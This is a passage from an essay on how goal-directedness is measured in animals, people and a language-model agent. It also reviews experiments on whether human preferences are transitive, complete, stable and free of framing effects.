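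The experiments show that when an outcome clearly loses its value and people understand this, most of them largely stop acting to get it, even after thousands of repetitions. They do not establish what percentage of human behaviour is goal-directed. The results are good evidence for the preference-based account in simple choices made over a few days, but everyday habits develop over years and people pay less attention to them. In a field experiment cited by de Wit and colleagues, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room.

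### The intentional stance and its critics

Experimenters know that rats like food, and they can remove its appeal, but with an unfamiliar program they may not know what to devalue. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion that can be applied to anything. On his view, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it is a good way of predicting what it will do, whatever is going on inside. One can try to predict a satnav's next instruction from the physics of its parts, from what its designers built it to do, or by supposing that it wants to get the driver to the airport and believes that the motorway is blocked. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance. Fernandez's test for the twitching robot applied the same idea.

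Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the intentional stance will help much with advanced AI. It works when we already have a good idea of what a system is likely to want, as we do with other people and the tools we make, but we may have no such idea about a neural network with a trillion parameters. He also objects that behavioural definitions ignore the limits of an agent's reasoning. A poor chess player may be trying to win but fail to find the best moves. An observer who assumes that anyone with a goal acts optimally must conclude that the player does not want to win, or invent some strange goal that the bad moves serve perfectly.

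Ngo therefore proposes to look at a system's cognition. He lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed, each a matter of degree:

- understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- considering a wide range of plans, including long ones;
- choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- taking account of effects that are far away or a long time off;
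- working as a unified whole towards the plan it judges best;
- changing its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these, and a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little of the third. Humans have all six but are far from perfect on some, since their goals conflict and they often follow rules regardless of the outcome. The devaluation test covers choice by outcomes and flexibility, but a rat can pass it without any long-term plans, so passing is weak evidence that a system would pursue a large goal over years.

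Ngo also distinguishes an agent's own goals from what evolution or a designer selected it to do well. An insect can contribute to a complex colony without any idea of the colony's needs. Similarly, a program's success at a task does not show that the task is its goal. The drawback of his approach is that it requires recognising planning and goals inside the system. Ngo finds it hard to say exactly what an explicitly represented goal is, even in a human brain.

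### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure that allows for imperfect agents. In its main example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and moves towards the cheese or away from it. The measure is how much it helps to predict the mouse's movement if we assume that it wants the cheese.

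The observer picks a candidate utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, the observer then takes the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of model mice, from one that always goes towards the cheese to one that always avoids it, and none of them assumes more about the mouse than its level of success. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best of these models, minus the accuracy of assuming that the mouse chooses at random. For a single decision with n possible actions,

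MEG_U(π) = max over q of E_π[ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

where MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", π is the mouse's actual policy, and q is one of the model policies for the utility function U. The term q(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s, and E_π is the average over what the mouse actually does. With several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model assigns that move a probability of 0.9, so its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325. Random choice assigns each move a probability of one half, so its average log probability is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the mouse goes towards the cheese in nine out of ten moves, that record is about forty times as probable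 under the 90% model as under random choice.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, one that did so 80% of the time would score 0.19, and one that chose at random would score 0. If the only model were a perfect cheese-seeker, a single wrong move would have probability zero and rule out the goal. Including models with every level of success avoids this and deals with much of Ngo's worry about limited reasoning. However, this approach treats mistakes as random, and a real agent's mistakes may follow a pattern.

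A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because avoiding it that consistently is also unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative sign. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a higher score on a bigger task does not by itself mean a stronger goal.

The score may not distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. If an agent's choices affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, the agent will score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. An observer can therefore detect that the agent is pursuing a goal without waiting a week, but may not learn what it ultimately cares about.

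When the observer does not know the goal, the method computes a score for each utility function in a class and keeps the highest. The class has to be restricted, because if it includes twitching as a goal, the twitching robot gets the maximum score.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their extreme examples, a mouse is in a grid that has no cheese, or a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Pursuing the goal then looks just like wandering about. They think the black-hole case depends on how one sets up the model, but if every move has the same utility, the most random policy is a coin toss and the goal-directedness score is zero. A mouse that badly wants cheese would also score zero in an empty grid, so a zero can result from the test setup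 rather than from the mouse's lack of a goal.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in the original grid all three goals predict the same moves. Changing the circumstances can help distinguish them. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a large meal of bread, its goal was probably to stop being hungry, and if it goes just as eagerly for a replacement piece, it did not want that piece in particular. But there are always finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

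Goals are harder to detect when agents interact. If two mice are after the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal diagrams the measure uses cannot handle decisions that depend on each other in this way, and that the computation needed for the game-theoretic alternatives grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

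They conclude that a score only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but less damaging than their title suggests. Observers have to choose the variables and the candidate goals, but those who choose the same ones will get the same score, and a model that fits by luck is likely to fail when someone moves the cheese.

### Looking inside a language-model agent

If a system fails at a task, it may lack the ability rather than the goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore estimate a system's abilities separately and then assess how fully it uses them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues also looked inside the system to see whether its mistakes made sense given how it internally represented the situation. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a grid written out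 as text, and it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on quirks of particular layouts.

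In the most interesting behavioural test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. This is a kind of devaluation test for an instrumental goal, and the model mostly passed, since it picked up the key far less often than before. The remaining attraction to the key looks a little like a habit. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

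To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were right for about 70% of squares. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but did poorly on walls.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal according to the map, including 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the model's errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

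This is suggestive, but there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal, so a wrong move would sometimes match even an unrelated map by chance. The real grid also predicted about 87% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map did. The decoded map's figure rose above the real grid's when a move counted as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the model and the goal, but more moves count as right under this looser test.

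Probes could also partly predict the model's future moves. Before the model reasoned about the task in text, a probe got its first five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66%, up from 42%) but worse at predicting the longer sequence. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal activity from the general layout towards the next step.

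None of this shows that the model uses the map to choose its moves. A probe can find information that plays no part in what a model does, just as Davidson's Larry wanted a cream soda but may have gone to the barber's for some other reason. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where they had moved the goal or the model. Its choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Changing single layers at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes interventions as the way to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

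## Whether human preferences are well defined

People who stop working for a snack once they have had enough are acting on a preference, but only about whether to have more of that snack. A utility function requires a ranking of every option a person might face, and the ranking must stay the same however the person is asked about it. Psychologists and economists have looked for such a ranking by asking people to choose between options, price them, and then choose again. People's answers fit a single ranking well on some of these tests and badly on others.

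### Preferences that run in circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles to try to produce choices that violate transitivity. Gamble *a* offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so gamble *e* offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing *a* with *e*.

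Tversky screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates, and eight showed signs of circular preferences. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight were circular in this way, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

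Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show why this can mislead. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places, and she always picks the nearer one. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, on Wednesdays beside the library, and on Fridays across the street from the coffee shop. Over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices are therefore circular, although she ranks the three places consistently on any given day.

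Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore used a different test. If a person has some transitive ranking on every occasion, then whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. It follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P is the proportion of occasions on which she makes each choice. The advisor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time fails with 1.1, even though those majority choices look orderly.

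Tversky's participant also fails. This person chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and a over e 15% of the time, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each pair was presented only 20 times, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that someone whose rankings were always transitive could easily produce a departure this large by chance (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight participants violated the test significantly, and another was on the borderline. The researchers then ran the experiment on 18 unscreened Illinois undergraduates, using three sets of gambles. One student violated the test significantly, in two of the sets. Four of 107 data sets that pooled answers from many people also failed, which is about what chance would produce.

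A person with intransitive preferences could still pass this test. For example, someone whose preferences ran in a circle one way half the time and the opposite way the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, and so would pass. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts their approach with one that looks at a person's whole pattern of answers and allows for random errors. But *Risky decision making* (2016) lists studies by supporters of both approaches that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

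More recent work partly supports Tversky. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed his data and four later studies that used the same gambles, 116 people in all. It fitted a model in which people weigh the difference in odds against the difference in prizes. In this model, a difference twice as large may count for more than twice as much, so preferences can run in a circle. A version of the model that violates one of the two tests of transitivity was the best fit for about a fifth of the participants. The violations were also fairly predictable. Of 29 people whose other choices suggested that their majority preferences would run in a circle, 20 gave strong evidence of it, compared with 5 of 31 people whose other choices did not.

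On this evidence, a minority of people follow a rule that produces circular preferences, at least with gambles designed to bring it out, while most people's choices fit transitive rankings. But those rankings may differ from one occasion to the next. The advisor's ranking changed for a reason anyone could discover. She prefers a short walk, and that preference is stable if the observer includes the distance to each place when describing the outcomes. Nobody has found a similar reason for a student who picks gamble a over gamble b on one trial and b over a on another.

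### When the question changes the answer

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more regular kind of inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- the safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

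The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet, and later sees each bet separately and gives the lowest price at which she would sell it. She asks $3.88 for the safer bet and $7.50 for the long shot. The students in the first experiment departed from the average value of such bets by about as much. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, she likes the long shot as much as $7.50, prefers $7.50 to $3.88, likes $3.88 as much as the safer bet, and prefers the safer bet to the long shot. A dealer could sell her the long shot for $7.50, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for $3.88, leaving her $3.62 poorer and with no bet.

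In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs and then priced the bets. When they had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. The students rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not, so they were not choosing carelessly between bets they cared little about.

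The effect was weaker when 66 students stated the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. The predicted reversal then occurred 51% of the time and its opposite 27%. In a third experiment, 14 students received long individual instructions, reconsidered every answer twice, and played the bets for money. The figures were then 56% and 11%. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from poor experimental methods, but their results confirmed the effect.

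Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People were more likely to choose the safer bet when the long shot's possible loss was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the loss made no difference to which bet they priced higher. A larger prize on the long shot made people more likely to price it higher (0.55) but had no effect on their choices (−0.03). An observer who saw only the students' prices would therefore reach a different conclusion about what they cared about than one who saw only their choices.

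Measurements of people's willingness to take risks have the same problem. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that the results depended systematically on how people were asked.

Rewording a question can change which option most people choose. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the first. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for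 a project published in 2014 and found the same effect at about half the original size.

Critics pointed out that "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200, in which case the two groups were answering different questions. How completely the options are described affects the size and even the direction of the result, but *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* finds that the effect persists when the descriptions state both the good and the bad outcomes.

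### Arbitrary prices and unnoticed swaps

If people have a settled idea of what things are worth to them, an irrelevant number should not change it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in a 2003 paper, "Coherent Arbitrariness". They showed 55 students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked each to write the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar price. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price and then gave the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

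The students still ranked the products similarly. Almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for a longer noise. Ariely and his colleagues concluded that people's first valuation may be close to arbitrary and that later ones are then consistent with it.

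Later experiments have found weaker anchoring. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only very small effects on the prices of goods and lotteries. A 2014 repetition of the noise experiment by Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a smaller effect than the original, and it was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis found a moderate average effect. Arbitrary numbers therefore often do affect the prices people give, but the original keyboard results are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

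Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people know what they have chosen. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter including those they reported afterwards. Many gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. One man gave his liking for earrings as a reason, but the woman he had chosen was not wearing any.

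The team got similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the swaps. They missed about half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. But Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found in 2013 that participants noticed 80% of swapped photographs after an interviewer had guided them back through how they made their choice, compared with 33% without the interview.

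These experiments are better evidence about self-knowledge than about preferences. Someone can prefer one face to another, act on that preference, and then fail to notice a swap because she trusts the experimenter and has stopped paying attention. The experiments do show that the reasons people fluently give for a choice may have had no part in producing it. In a follow-up that bears more directly on preferences, people saw the same pairs again and were more likely to choose a face they had earlier rejected if the experimenter had led them to believe they had chosen it.

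### Consistency across many choices

The experiments described so far used situations in which the researchers expected people to choose inconsistently. In a 2014 paper, "Who Is (More) Rational?", Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman instead measured how consistent people are over a range of ordinary-looking decisions. They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In every problem, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The cost of putting money in each account changed from problem to problem.

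Suppose someone picks division A when B would have cost 95% of her budget, and in another problem picks B when A would have cost 90% of it. No utility function on which more money is better can fit both choices, because each time she passed over an option that would have left her with money to spare. The researchers measured how serious such contradictions are by calculating how much they would have to shrink every budget to remove them all. Here, shrinking the budgets to 95% is enough, because B is then no longer cheaper than the budget she had when she picked A. Her score is 0.95, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1.

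Participants scored 0.88 on average, well above simulated people who chose at random. Younger, richer and better-educated participants tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after controlling for income and education, so the test probably measures something about how well people make decisions outside the laboratory.

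A high score is limited evidence that people already had a ranking, for two reasons. First, the test checks only consistency. A participant who put everything into the same account every time would score 1, even though the other account would often have given a bigger prize with the same probability. Second, everyone made all 25 decisions in one session. Ariely's students were also consistent within a session, after starting from a number unrelated to what they wanted.

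### Options that a person cannot rank

Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Violating it is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a woman has places to train as a nurse and as a violin maker, and after thinking hard about both careers she prefers neither. The hospital then offers her £500 a year more. She prefers nursing with the extra money to nursing without it, so if she had been indifferent between the two careers, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid nursing place to making violins. She is still undecided, so she was not indifferent. Since she has no preference between the careers either, her preferences are incomplete.

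This is the small-improvement argument, which philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used to argue that some options are incommensurable, or at least that none of them is simply better than, worse than or equal to another. Donald Regan and others reply that the woman is only uncertain. Someone looking at two large jars of coins may be unable to tell which holds more, even after one more coin is dropped into the left jar. Yet either one jar holds more or they hold the same number. Likewise, one career may be better for her by far more than £500 a year, and she may not know which.

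When someone cannot rank two jobs she has never done, uncertainty must be part of the explanation. Uncertainty explains less when a person knows both options well. In Chang's example, someone has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and prefers neither, and would still not prefer the coffee if it were slightly more fragrant. If the drinker's own tastes do not settle an exact ranking of the two drinks, it is hard to say what would, whereas a jar holds a definite number of coins even if nobody has counted them.

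Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a similar point about someone choosing between a small flat close to nature and a building far from nature that has flats of every size. The largest flat in the building is clearly better than the small flat near nature. Complete preferences require an exact size at which flats in the building become better, and Thoma thinks that a person's desires for space and greenery often do not determine one. People then fall back on simple rules, which can give them circular preferences. Suppose a medium-sized flat beats a small one on size and commute, a large one beats the medium one on size and nature, and the small one beats the large one on commute and nature. Someone who just counts advantages will prefer the medium flat to the small one, the large one to the medium one, and the small one to the large one.

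Most of the choice experiments could not have detected incompleteness. Tversky's participants had to pick a gamble on every trial, and Regenwetter and colleagues object that forced choices rule out both indifference and the absence of a preference. A person who has no preference between two gambles will still pick one, and if the choice varies between trials, the observer will record it as inconsistency.

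Incomplete preferences can also lead a person through a series of choices that leaves her worse off. The woman might give up nursing with the extra £500 to become a violin maker, since she does not prefer nursing, and later give up making violins for nursing without the extra money. Each exchange is acceptable to her, but together they cost her £500 a year. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person would settle on complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that rationality requires this and suggest representing a person's preferences with several values or a range instead of one number.

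### Whether there is a true preference to recover

On one reading of these findings, people have complete and stable preferences, but noise and mistakes hide them. Noise explains much of the variation in the transitivity experiments and why Choi's participants were nearly but not fully consistent. Other choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and nobody supposes they wanted to pay more. Much of the work on machines that learn from people's choices relies on this reading.

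Preference reversals mostly go in one direction, so noise alone does not explain them, and a defender of this reading has to treat them as systematic mistakes. Many behavioural economists do so, and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full information, unlimited ability to reason, complete attention and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this purifying preferences.

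Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it is often impossible to say which choice was the mistake. They describe an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told the mug is yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

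Infante and his colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still not rank one above the other, because neither logic nor Joe's tastes need determine how much enjoyment to give up for better health. Hausman would say that the position of the food is no reason to choose it. Infante and his colleagues reply that a person can accept this and still have no answer to which is better.

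They conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. No psychological theory supports this assumption. The distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking does not justify it, because deliberate thinking is also a psychological process, and nobody has shown that it produces complete and consistent preferences on its own.

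Thoma thinks purification can be defended without the inner agent, by saying that purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, given her desires, whether or not she has them yet. But there may be several equally good ways of making her preferences consistent. One example is a version of the Allais paradox, a standard counterexample to the independence axiom. Many people would rather have €250 million for certain than enter a lottery in which 89 of 100 tickets pay that amount, ten pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of €1.25 billion to an 11% chance of €250 million. If money is all they care about, expected utility theory does not allow both preferences. A person could become consistent by taking more risk in the first choice or less in the second, and Thoma suspects that often nothing about her makes one of these changes the correct one.

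Slovic argues that people construct many of their preferences when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. This fits the reversals especially well, because across the 49 pairs of bets, different features of a bet affected prices and choices. It also fits anchoring and framing, and it explains why people can be consistent within one session without having had a ranking beforehand. But people also bring lasting desires to the question, such as those for money, health or a short commute, and an answer that ignored those desires would be a mistake in the ordinary sense.

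Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticism supports a third reading, on which a person may have no single underlying preference. This goes further than Slovic's view, since a preference constructed on the spot could still be the only correct one, just as a sum worked out on the spot has only one correct answer. The mug experiment and the small-improvement argument are the best evidence for the third reading. Preference reversals are weaker evidence, because people might overprice long shots by starting from the prize and adjusting too little. A defender of purification would say that, if so, their choices may reflect what they want better than the prices they state.

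Each of the three readings is probably right for some choices. The energy customers made mistakes, Joe may have no true preference between cake and fruit, and the students in the betting experiments fall somewhere in between. An observer who can't tell these cases apart can still rely on comparisons that come out the same however she asks. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule of this kind, under which one option counts as better for a person than another if that person would not choose the second under any circumstances when the first is available.

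Suppose someone would value a mug at $7.12 when selling it and at $3.12 when choosing between it and money. By either method, she prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug. The methods disagree about the mug and $5, so a rule that counts only the preferences they agree on leaves those two unranked. On the first reading, she has a preference between them that the methods failed to detect. On the second, she will form one when asked, and the wording of the question may determine which. On the third, her preferences may not rank the two at all.

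On all three readings, people have a partial ranking of their options. They reliably ask for more money to listen to an unpleasant noise for longer, prefer a better wine to a worse one and a prize to nothing, and most of them stop working for food they no longer want. This ranking is enough to predict much of what people do when one option is clearly better by their own standards. When the options are close, or good in different ways, a prediction must also account for how the question is worded, and the same person may answer differently a week later.

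## How human preferences change

A person who answers the same question differently a week later may want something new, or she may want the same thing but have changed her mind about how to get it. Someone who starts cycling to work after years of driving may have the same preferences but different beliefs or circumstances. She may also just be in a good mood on a sunny morning and drive again the next day. But if she has come to value exercise for its own sake, her preferences have changed, because she now ranks fully described world-states differently. An observer can sometimes tell these cases apart when only one thing changes at a time. If she goes back to driving when petrol gets cheaper, the price was probably her reason for cycling.

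Some apparent changes of taste disappear once we describe more carefully what the person wants. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of wanting lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate ice cream on Friday. On both days he wants to enjoy what he eats. His brother, who hated broccoli, once saw no point in learning to like it because he would then end up eating it. The argument is absurd because the brother also cares about enjoying his food, and he would enjoy broccoli if he learned to like it.

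Giving in to temptation is harder to classify. Pettigrew thinks that someone who puts health before pleasure but eats a whole box of chocolates keeps her values while an urge interferes with acting on them. If her preferences had changed for those few minutes, he argues, she would feel no conflict, and tempted people usually do. He contrasts two atheists who call for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill does it out of terror, against values he still holds. Brenda found God on a trip to the Vatican, when she still expected to live for many years, and is acting on her new values. The two requests look the same, so an observer has to know what led up to them to tell which one reflects a change in values.

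### Explaining new behaviour with old tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar in everyone, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. In their model, people ultimately want things like the appreciation of music, which they produce for themselves using the goods they buy, their time and their skill.

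A man who listens to a lot of Mozart gets better at appreciating it. Suppose an hour of listening gives him one unit of appreciation at age 20 and three at 40. A unit then takes him 20 minutes instead of an hour, so he consumes more appreciation, as he might consume more of a good whose price fell. Stigler and Becker call his accumulated skill "consumption capital". With heroin, by contrast, each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses will produce. The same euphoria then takes more heroin, so the user gets less euphoria. If he is unwilling to give up much of it, he takes more heroin to make up part of the loss, and his use grows although his tastes are the same.

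Several kinds of behaviour can be explained without assuming that people's final preferences change. Habits save people the effort of gathering information and deciding afresh. When a country develops, older people change their ways less than the young because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. Advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them. An observer can try to rule out these explanations before concluding that someone's final preferences have changed.

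The claim that tastes are fixed is very hard to test. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis allows no direct proof, and they call it trivial, since it only tells economists to apply their usual reasoning as widely as possible. They want economists to judge it by how well it explains behaviour, but nobody can directly observe consumption capital. If the man listens to more Mozart, an economist can say that his capital grew, and if he stops, that it shrank or that something else became cheaper. Economists can reconcile fixed tastes with any evidence by appealing to hidden factors, just as they can fit a utility function to any behaviour by describing outcomes in enough detail.

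The theory does make some predictions. For example, a tax on a harmful addiction such as heroin should reduce addicts' use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficial one such as music should reduce it a lot. Researchers could test this if they could establish which addictions are harmful without relying on how people respond to prices. Stigler and Becker also suggest using that response to tell the two kinds apart, but an economist who does so cannot then count it as evidence for the theory.

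Other changes cannot be treated this way. Pettigrew imagines Fernando, who wants to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. To say that his tastes stay the same, we need something he values throughout that giving to charity provides now and giving to his children will provide later. "Getting what he prefers at the time" fits every such case, but it only redescribes the change.

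### Plans that people do not keep

Preferences can also reverse when nothing has changed except the date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan for her future spending would still follow it later if everything turned out as she expected. He found that in general she would not. People discount the future, valuing a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. The person will keep to her plan if the benefit's value falls by the same proportion with every day of delay, but she may abandon it if that proportion varies with the length of the delay.

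Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known pattern of this kind. Value falls steeply over the first days of delay and more gently after that. In a simple version, a sum of money is worth its amount divided by one plus the delay in days, though real people are usually more patient than this. Suppose a woman can have £10 on one day or £15 the day after. When the first day is ten days away, she prefers the £15, because it is worth £1.25 to her and the £10 is worth about £0.91. When that day arrives, she prefers the £10, because the £15 is worth only £7.50 to her.

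| When she compares them | Value of £10 | Value of £15 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the £10 is due | 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 | 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 | £15 |
| On the day the £10 is due | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | 15 ÷ 2 = 7.50 | £10 |

If value instead halved with every day of delay, she would prefer the £10 at both times. Ten days earlier, each amount would be worth 1,024 times less to her, but the ratio between their values would be the same.

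In one sense the woman's preferences have not changed, because she applies the same rule on both days. But her ranking of two world-states has reversed, since the £10 and the £15 arrive on the same calendar dates whenever she compares them. Strotz distinguished caring about the date on which something happens from caring about how soon it happens. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason will not get stronger as the day approaches. But if he cares about the champagne more because it is close, his ranking will shift as time passes.

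Someone who foresees such a reversal can commit herself in advance. Strotz took his motto from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite low returns, and his choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he would have earned interest by being paid sooner. He thought people don't commit themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want later or what opportunities they will have. Someone who cannot commit herself can still choose the best plan among those she will carry out. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists who wrote about commitment, including Strotz, had not dealt directly with self-control.

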